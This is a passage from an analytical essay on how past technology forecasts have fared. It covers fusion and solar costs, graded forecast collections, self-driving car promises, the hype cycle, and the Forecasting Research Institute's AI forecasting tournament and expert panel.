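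The planners were asking for money, and they attached their most attractive dates to the budgets they were least likely to get, so those dates were never tested. One expert quoted by Gizmodo still expects progress "in proportion to resources and funding", which may be true but can be used to excuse almost any delay. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 similarly assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If someone did, the forecast could not be graded, but the headline above it, which left out that condition, would still be wrong.

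### Solar costs fell faster than forecast

Solar panels already worked, so forecasters mostly asked how quickly they would get cheaper. Overestimating future costs amounts to predicting too late a date for panels to become cheap enough to compete.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, tested two ways of forecasting the costs of six energy technologies. One was to ask experts for probabilities, and the other was to extend past trends with a simple formula. They compared forecasts starting from various past years with actual costs in 2019.

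The formulas used either Moore's law or Wright's law. Under Moore's law, named after a regularity in computer chips, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. If the starting cost is C₀ and total production rises from Q₀ to Q, the new cost is C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b), where a larger b means that costs fall faster as production grows. A 20% fall per doubling corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

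The formulas' ranges captured the 2019 costs better than the experts' did, and their medians were closer. But Meng and colleagues also found that every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, predicting that costs would fall later than they did.

Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that public policy, social change and markets transformed the energy sector. Such changes could make a forecast wrong even if it used a correct formula. Suppose costs follow Wright's law, falling by 20% each time total production doubles, and a forecaster expects it to double every four years. After three doublings in twelve years, the cost would be 51% of what it was. If subsidies make production double every two years instead, there will be six doublings in that time and the cost will fall to 26%, so the forecast will be almost twice the actual cost.

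Fusion forecasts depended on funding, and solar forecasts depended on how many panels people would buy. Fusion planners got less money than their early dates required, while solar manufacturers seem to have had more demand than forecasters assumed. Part of the difference between the two records may therefore come from mistakes about politics and markets rather than general optimism or pessimism about engineering.

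Experts also have a social reason to be cautious when forecasting costs. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says that experts risk being laughed out of the room if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years (about 15% a year), even though solar costs fell that much. Even after that fall, many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar and batteries, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

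The experts' forecasts were overconfident as well as too late. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 costs than the formulas did. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with the real values falling outside the experts' ranges too frequently.

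None of this proves that energy forecasts generally predict progress too late. Laura Diaz Anadon, who co-wrote the comparison, cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the comparison covers one period and technologies whose costs are correlated. If the same climate policies made several of these technologies cheaper, the forecast errors are weaker evidence than independent errors would be. Quartz also notes that the adoption of renewable energy has lagged even where costs were lower than forecast, so someone could have predicted the fall in solar prices too late and still expected the energy transition too early.

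### What happens when someone grades hundreds of forecasts

People choose fusion and solar as examples because they are extreme. Larger collections of technology forecasts are less memorable but a fairer test.

One of the best-known sets of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds graded the list. They used a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). About 45% of the forecasts averaged "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate. The judges gave high grades to the forecasts of cheap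 worldwide communication and of computers throughout business, and their worst grades to those of human hibernation and of mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen, partly because a second list, of "less likely" innovations, already included chances as high as 83%. If so, they were hugely overconfident. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of a hundred events, 45 of which happen, gets a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for giving each event 50%. But their wording was loose, and Muehlhauser acknowledges that they may have meant something weaker.

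All the failures were overestimates of progress, but the test could hardly have revealed underestimates. Kahn and Wiener listed innovations they expected by 2000. An innovation that arrived in 1970 counted as a success, even if they had expected it much later, and one they never thought of is not on the list.

Their record also varied by field. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, and that no other field did better than 50%. The economist John Kay reached a similar view of the same forecasters in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He writes that anyone in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* likewise accepts the general impression that technology forecasts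 are far too optimistic, but lists computers and wireless telephony as exceptions.

Studies that record the year each event happened can detect forecasts that were too late as well as too early. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts in a sample of about 300 and found that only two affected accuracy. Quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones, and short-horizon forecasts were more accurate than long-horizon ones. Forecasts were as likely to predict events too late as too early. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an extension of the project to 1,055 forecasts again found an advantage for numerical trends and short horizons.

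Carie Mullins, a co-author of that work, later graded forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from space technology to population, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The forecasts came from 16 documents, and Mullins could check 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if its error was no more than 30% of the horizon, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

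| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Events that happened | Average date error for those events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 52 | 0.6 years too early |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 25 | 0.4 years too late |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 63 | 1.4 years too late |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 64 | 0.8 years too late |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 19 | 6.3 years too late |

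Mullins concludes that long-range forecasts are equally likely to be early or late. This is the best evidence against a general early bias, but the averages cover only events that have happened, so they leave out any predicted technology that has not yet arrived. After Mullins removed twelve outliers, 187 of the remaining 423 forecasts had no arrival date to compare, though some of these were not about arrival. A forecast of population in 2000, for example, can be wrong without being early or late. The same omission presumably affects the even split that Fye and colleagues found.

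In the expert row, forecasters look pessimistic if judged only by the 19 events that happened, which they dated six years too late on average. But about two-thirds of what they forecast had not happened, which suggests they were too optimistic. Nearly all of these forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND study, so the results may reflect that study more than experts in general. Some of its entries are also hard to interpret. One is a forecast that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

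The two projects also differ in their findings on expert forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that experts best predicted whether something would happen, while quantitative methods best predicted when. In the long-range sample, about two-thirds of the events forecast from quantitative trends happened, compared with about a third of those forecast by experts. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true, and that experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else.

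All of these percentages are weak evidence. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* concludes that it is difficult to learn much from such exercises, because the forecasts are often too vague to grade, rarely come with probabilities, and usually have nothing to compare them with. Together, the percentages support a narrower claim than either fusion or solar would suggest: forecasters often expect events that don't happen by the deadline, but when the events do happen, the predicted dates are about as likely to be too late as too early.

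### Single projects and mass-produced units

The most promising explanation for the difference between fusion and solar is how engineers improve each technology. The fusion planners needed four large machines in a row, and the design of each depended on results from the one before. If each machine had an 80% chance of working on schedule, all four would do so only 41% of the time. A planner who adds up the most likely duration of each step will therefore tend to name an early date, even if each step looks reasonable. Everyone is waiting for the first working plant, and a delay at any step pushes back its date.

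Manufacturers make the same solar panel millions of times, so they can try a change on one production line, keep it if it works and lose little if it fails. Each improvement makes panels cheaper without anyone having to finish a large project first. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains that small units can also spread faster than centralized plants because they need less capital and carry less risk, but that their spread is particularly hard to project.

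Some direct evidence supports this explanation. The trend formulas tested by Meng and colleagues give lower 2030 costs for the more modular technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method, published by Sievert and colleagues in 2024, in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much customization it needs. The researchers use these ratings to estimate how fast costs will fall, so the experts don't have to predict future costs, which they do badly. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the estimated ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83–100%.

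Still, fusion and solar differ in more than size. The fusion forecasts are about when fusion power will first work, while the solar forecasts are about the price of a technology that already exists. It would be fairer to compare the fusion forecasts with forecasts of when the first solar cell would work, made before anyone had built one.

AI has features of both solar power and fusion. Its computing power comes from mass-produced chips, and developers can track many of its abilities along measured trends. Forecasts about computers also did unusually well in the samples graded by Albright and by Fye and colleagues, though Fye and colleagues could not explain why. These are reasons to expect trend-based forecasts of particular AI abilities to be too late at least as often as too early. However, like a working fusion plant, AGI would be the first of its kind, and forecasters do not even have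 an agreed list of the machines that must still be built to reach it.

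## Self-driving cars and the hype cycle

Forecasts about self-driving cars had to predict both when engineers would first build a car that could drive itself and when companies would put large numbers of them on the road. Forecasts about fusion and solar power each involved only one of these two kinds of prediction. In the 2010s, executives promised both by particular dates. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, so we can work out how late many of these promises were.

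### What the companies promised

In August 2013 Nissan (2013) announced that it would be ready by 2020 with several "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" at realistic prices. As evidence, its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, cited his 2007 pledge of a mass-market electric car by 2010, which Nissan had met. But the announcement never defined "Autonomous Drive". The cars on show could keep to a lane, change lanes and avoid collisions on a highway. Nissan also said the technology would give "true independence" to old people and people with disabilities, which suggests a car that needs no capable driver. A later statement, Nissan's *Carlos Ghosn Outlines Launch Timetable for Autonomous Drive Technologies*, used the weaker meaning, in which drivers would remain in control "at the wheel", unlike in the completely self-driving cars that other companies were testing.

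Ford was much more exact. In August 2016, under chief executive Mark Fields, it announced that it intended to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in commercial operation in 2021, in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would meet Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, meaning it could drive without human help, but only in certain places and conditions.

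A month later John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, went further and said he expected self-driving cars to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years (Krisher, *Exec*, Associated Press, 2016). Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) reports that Lyft expected the cars to drive fixed routes as early as 2017 and flexible routes below 25 miles per hour as soon as 2018, and to provide all of its rides within ten years. Zimmer also thought that car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities by 2025 (The Christian Science Monitor, *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025*).

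Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has made the most promises about self-driving cars, and the best known come from an investor event in April 2019. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes the schedule. Tesla would finish the self-driving features in 2019. By the second quarter of 2020 it would be confident that nobody in the car needed to touch the wheel or look out of the window, and by the end of 2020 regulators in some places would start to approve this. Musk then said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". The number was so large because he expected a software update to turn customers' existing cars into robotaxis.

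These are some of the dates Musk and Tesla have given for a self-driving car. Their descriptions of it ranged from "complete autonomy" to driving more reliably than a human.

| Said in | Expected by | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | June 2018 | 3 years |
| December 2015 | About December 2017 | 2 years |
| November 2018 | 2019 | About 1 year |
| April 2019 | Second quarter of 2020 | About 1 year |
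| July 2020 | End of 2020 | 5 months |
| January 2021 | End of 2021 | 11 months |
| April 2022 | End of 2022 | 8 months |
| May 2023 | End of 2023 | 7 months |
| July 2025 | End of 2025, in some areas | 5 months |
| October 2026 | Second quarter of 2027, in robotaxi areas | 5–8 months |

The wait fell from three years to one, as it should when a project is getting closer, but then it stayed at a year or less for eight years. Musk gave no percentages, though he called himself "very confident" in 2019 and "highly confident" in 2021. A forecaster who gave 90% to each of the seven dates from November 2018 to July 2025 would have a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than saying 50% every time. By the third or fourth miss, Musk had the feedback that forecasters of AGI lack, and his dates stayed just as close. (He has also given near dates for AGI.)

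Some of Tesla's promises did come true, mostly modest ones made a few months ahead. In June 2025 Musk said that a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house on 28 June, and one did. In January 2026 he said that Tesla would start producing the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, in April. Production did start that month, though very slowly.

### The disappointment after 2018

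In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars, with a backup driver aboard, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Uber stopped its tests for months. A year later in Detroit, Jim Hackett, who had replaced Fields at Ford, said the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive.

Several companies then gave up their self-driving projects. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020, and Lyft agreed to sell its own in April 2021, five months before self-driving cars were supposed to be providing most of its rides. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their self-driving system, and Ford turned to features that assist a human driver. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran robotaxis in San Francisco until October 2023, when one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended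 Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

During the same years, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, got its cars to work. In October 2020 it opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Anyone who judged the technology by the companies that had made the loudest promises could easily have missed this.

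### Robotaxis in late 2026

*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and operated in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg figures that put more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The lower limits for the ten largest fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars.

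The best data come from California, where companies must report to a state regulator. In September 2026 Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. But *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) also reports signs of strain. Third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's, partly because Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. The cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider, and remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per hundred rides.

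The business is also not yet profitable. The division of Alphabet that contains Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Waymo is behind on its latest expansion plan. In February it operated in six metropolitan areas and planned to add more than 20 cities during 2026, but by the end of October it had added about nine.

Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller. It began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, and Tesla missed Musk's target of removing the monitors by the end of that year. By November 2026 it was running cars without monitors in five cities in Texas and three in Florida. In October the authorised driverless fleet in Texas was 362 Model Y cars and 449 Cybercabs, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). Clubic's *Tesla repousse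 la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* reports that the cars mostly drive at low speed and away from highways, often in a small part of each city.

Human drivers still provide nearly all rides. Uber (2026) expected to have about 700 driverless vehicles on its platform by the end of the year. Waymo's cars in California average at most about 24 rides a day. At that rate, Uber's 700 vehicles would provide 1.5 million rides a quarter, or about 0.04% of the 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries, that its customers made in the third quarter.

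### How late each promise was

| Promise | Due | Position in late 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan: several models with "Autonomous Drive" | 2020 | Nissan sells driver assistance but no car that drives itself | None on the weak reading; still open on the strong one |
| Ford: high-volume robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford gave up; Tesla runs a few hundred such cars | At most 4 years 8 months, and by another company |
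| Lyft: most rides in self-driving cars | September 2021 | Not close | More than 5 years so far |
| Lyft: car ownership almost over in major US cities | 2025 | Not close | About 1 year so far |
| Tesla: robotaxis that need no supervision, in some places | 2020 | Running in Texas and Florida | 5 to 6 years |
| Tesla: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | 811 authorised driverless cars in Texas, plus those in Florida | Nearly 6 years so far |

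The Ford entry covers the time from the end of 2021 to early September 2026, when the Cybercab took its first paying passengers. This is generous to Ford, because 449 cars is not a high volume. It is also unclear whether the Cybercab meets federal rules, which require a steering wheel and pedals. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation within hours of the first paid rides.

Self-driving forecasts look more accurate if we judge the arrival of the first working service separately from its spread. Waymo's service in Phoenix met the definition of Level 4 in 2020. If Ford had predicted only that some company would be running a commercial Level 4 service in 2021, it would have been right. Measured against Waymo's 2020 service, Zimmer's forecast of a low-speed service "as soon as" 2018 was about two years early. The promises that failed badly were about a particular company or a very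 large number of cars, and the promise of a million robotaxis was about both.

Skeptics were also wrong about when the first service would open. Krisher quotes Timothy Carone, a professor at Notre Dame, who thought Zimmer was too ambitious. Carone said cars that carry people on their own would probably not be ready for at least a decade. He was right about Lyft, but Waymo's service opened four years later. He did foresee that people in remote centres would watch over many cars at once and help when one could not handle a situation.

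A newer promise was also met only in part. In April 2025, Musk said that by the second half of 2026 Tesla's robotaxis would be in several US cities and would contribute meaningfully to its financial results (Mathews, 2025). The robotaxis did reach several cities, but in October 2026 Musk told investors that they would not "move the needle" that quarter, and he postponed the date for a noticeable effect to the following year.

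### Why plans run late

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and only about 30% finished by the day they had named. They also estimated how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and even that average, 49 days, was too short.

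Kahneman's explanation is that planners take an "inside view". They list the remaining steps, estimate each one and add them up, leaving out problems they can't yet identify. Planners who take the "outside view" ignore these details and look at how long similar projects took. Kahneman once helped to write a school textbook in Israel, and his team expected to finish in about two years. He then asked one of its members, an expert on school curricula, about other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had estimated about two years despite knowing this, and the book took another eight years to finish.

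Ford's 2016 announcement is a good example of the inside view. Ford named four investments and partnerships, each of which filled a real gap in its plan: cheaper laser sensors, image-processing software, a machine-vision system and detailed 3D maps. But no list of known needs could show how long it would take to deal with rare situations that nobody had yet thought of, such as a pedestrian lying under the car.

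Forecasters could have taken a simple outside view of Musk's April 2019 promise by looking at his record. Dennin's list of Musk's earlier statements contains five dated promises about self-driving that had already expired, and Tesla had missed all five. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the chance of success next time is (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 14%. This figure is rough because the five promises overlapped, but it is far below the certainty Musk expressed with "for sure".

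The outside view doesn't account for progress. By the start of 2026 Tesla had missed at least twelve such dates, so the formula gave it a 1/14, or 7%, chance of success, yet that year its robotaxis began running without a supervisor aboard. Including other companies would have given a much higher figure, because Waymo had been running cars that way for five years. The answer depends on which projects count as similar, and for a first-of-its-kind project like AGI people can choose the comparison that suits them. Skeptics can point to the AI founders' failed dates, and optimists to the good record of forecasts about computing.

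### Promises that raise money

The companies announced their dates to investors, recruits, regulators and rivals, and had reasons to want those people to believe them. The planning fallacy, which is an honest mistake about one's own project, may therefore not fully explain the dates.

In the sociology of technology, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip describe how such promises start a cycle. An engineer or company says what a technology will be able to do, and others contribute money, staff and attention. The promise then becomes a requirement, because the people who took the money have to show that they are working toward it. Rivals can't ignore it either. If one carmaker announces self-driving cars for 2021, another that says 2030 seems to have fallen behind, even if 2030 is the better estimate. When progress is slow, the easiest way to keep support may be a new promise that is at least as bold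 as the last. Even if nobody lies, cautious people attract less money, so we hear less from them, much as AI Impacts suggested for people who expect AGI late.

The events of 2016 fit this account well. Ford made its announcement on 16 August and presented it as part of a plan to be a leader in autonomous vehicles. Uber began carrying passengers in test cars in Pittsburgh in mid-September, and Zimmer published his essay on 18 September. In October, Musk promised that by the end of 2017 a car would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls. Dennin notes that Tesla's 2019 event came two days before the company was due to report quarterly results. In early May, less than two weeks after the event, Tesla raised more than $2 billion from investors.

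Timing alone can't show whether an executive believed a date. Ford seems to have believed its own, since it committed $1 billion to Argo AI in 2017. The evidence of a gap between public and private expectations is stronger for Tesla. In early 2021, when Musk was saying the cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human within the year, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software told California officials that Musk's claims did not match "engineering reality", according to the officials' memo. The planning fallacy can't explain that gap, because it would have affected the engineers too.

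Missing a date also hurts a company less than one might expect. Ford's announcement ended with the usual warning that actual results could "differ materially". In September 2024, a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors over Musk's statements about self-driving, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague for an investor to rely on. Investors will still fund a late technology once it works. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

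### The hype cycle and its record

Self-driving cars went from bold promises to disappointment and then to a working service. The consulting firm Gartner has sold a general model of this sequence since 1995, when its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first "hype cycle". The chart plots expectations over time. In the first stage, the innovation trigger, a breakthrough or demonstration attracts the press, often before there is a usable product. Publicity raises expectations to a peak of inflated expectations, when a few early successes hide many failures. When trials disappoint, interest falls into the trough of disillusionment, and some companies close. The survivors improve their products and learn what the technology is good for, which Gartner calls the slope of enlightenment. In the last stage, the plateau of productivity, ordinary customers adopt the technology.

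Self-driving cars are easy to place on this curve in hindsight, but the fit depends on whose expectations we plot. Gartner moved them to the peak in 2015, the year before Ford's and Lyft's promises. The closures from 2020 to 2024 look like a trough, and Waymo's growth looks like the slope. But Musk's expectations never fell, and Waymo opened its driverless service in the middle of the supposed trough.

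A single technology that fits the hype cycle would be weak evidence for it, because people remember the technologies that recovered. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer, 2010) examines how Gartner constructs the curve and follows energy technologies through several years of its charts. The curve combines a hump of public excitement with an S-shaped line for the technology's maturity. The vertical axis therefore measures enthusiasm on the left and something closer to usefulness on the right, and there is no reason why every technology should produce both in the same proportions. Many of the energy technologies did not move along the curve as the model predicted.

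Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own records for technologies that had gone through the cycle, and again found results that did not fit it. They thought that peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, but not necessarily with Gartner's model. In 2013, van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the pattern of hype varied a great deal.

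The investor Michael Mullany did a rougher but larger count in 2016, using Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved through the stages roughly as the curve implies. Some important ones, such as open-source software, hardly appeared on the charts at all. *The Economist* reached a similar result in 2024, estimating that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

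These counts depend on what Gartner chose to list and how it renamed or merged its categories, so a technology that vanished from the charts may have continued under another name. But a forecaster could still use the last figure. If six in ten technologies never recover, one in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovering, whereas the curve makes recovery look like the normal next step. The figure also doesn't indicate when recovery would come.

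A forecaster also can't use the curve to work out where a technology stands. A peak can be identified only after expectations have fallen, and a pause on the way up looks the same as the start of a slump. In 2019 someone with Gartner's chart could have expected self-driving cars to recover, but couldn't have used it to predict that Waymo would outlast Argo AI, or whether the recovery would take two years or twenty. Gartner does print an estimate beside each technology of how long it will take to reach the plateau, and can also mark one as likely to become obsolete first. Those are forecasts, but they come from the analysts' judgement, not from the shape of the curve. The curve can't be used to predict when any technology will arrive, including AGI, because it only describes what has already happened.

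## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the expert panel that followed

Anyone who wants a date for the arrival of AGI has to ask people, because the hype cycle can't provide one. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has been asking superforecasters and experts about AI since 2022. Enough of their forecasts have now come due to check how accurate they were.

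### A tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future well held any particular view of long-term risks.

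These 169 people answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results. The main AI results come from four tests. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

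| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. How badly they did depends on how closely the four results are connected. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures a 1 in 500 chance. But all four tests use written questions, two are about mathematics, and the same advances in language models raised the scores on all of them. If a single cause had decided all four results, the chance of all four could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The chance implied by each group's forecasts lies between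 these extremes.

An earlier set of contests had a similar result. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on tests including MATH from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. The experts' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated.

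The tournament's participants expected too much of climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

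In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect optimism about their own subject as much as knowledge of it. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both did much better than educated members of the public.

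Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend formula. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore doesn't show that extending a trend would have worked as well for AI.

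The organisers found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, with all correlations close to zero. This may be partly because 38 questions, many of them easy, can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well. Either way, the tournament doesn't help decide whose long-run forecasts to trust.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started a second project, which sends the same people five or six questions roughly once a month and is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. Experts receive $2,000 a year, and the institute gives prizes for accuracy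 under scoring rules that reward people for stating what they believe. For most quantities, panelists give a median and a range, with a 25% chance that the result falls below the range and a 25% chance that it falls above. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about eight minutes per question.

The panel's results depend on who accepted the invitation. Of those who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Another difference was that 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues adjusted for both differences, and the results barely changed. The four professions also gave similar forecasts, which is some evidence against people's choice of field explaining their dates. However, the panel did not separate AGI researchers from other computer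 scientists, and AI Impacts had found a gap between those two groups.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several of the panel's forecasts with what happened. The table combines his figures with the institute's own. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems. The time horizon, measured by the organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a set success rate, here 80%.

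| Measure | Forecast made | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | 31% | 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 33% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
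| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

The panel's first FrontierMath forecast was fairly accurate. The typical expert's middle range for the end of 2025 was 23% to 41%, and the result fell just inside the top of that range. The 2025 forecasts alone would have suggested that the panel had only slightly underestimated progress. But the typical expert's range for the end of 2027 was 38% to 70%, and the range for 2030 stopped at 93%, which the score passed nine months after the 2025 result.

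The programming forecast proved wrong even sooner. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, matching the median forecast for 2030. One reader pointed out that the test then had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the panel's forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two. With so few problems, solving one more or one fewer changes the score a lot, but that can't explain a five-year error.

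The forecast for METR's time horizon is less clearly wrong. The best time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and before the survey closed METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was slightly below the median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 hours from the superforecasters, but more than seven months of the year remained. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track.

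Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, the superforecasters and the public most of all. He is hardly a neutral judge, since he is a member of the panel and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also reports that two of his own five forecasts missed his stated ranges, both because they were much too slow, although he had expected more progress than most panelists. However, his median forecast of $225 billion for the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high, though the superforecasters' $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic was already too low by July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

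Grading a forecast before its date also favours the conclusion that it was too slow. If a panelist forecasts a score of 75% for 2030, a higher score in 2026 would prove the forecast too low, but nobody can prove it too high until 2030. The forecasts that came due at the end of 2025 don't have this bias, and they were also too low, but by less. AGI dates have the opposite problem, because only forecasts that were too early can have failed so far.

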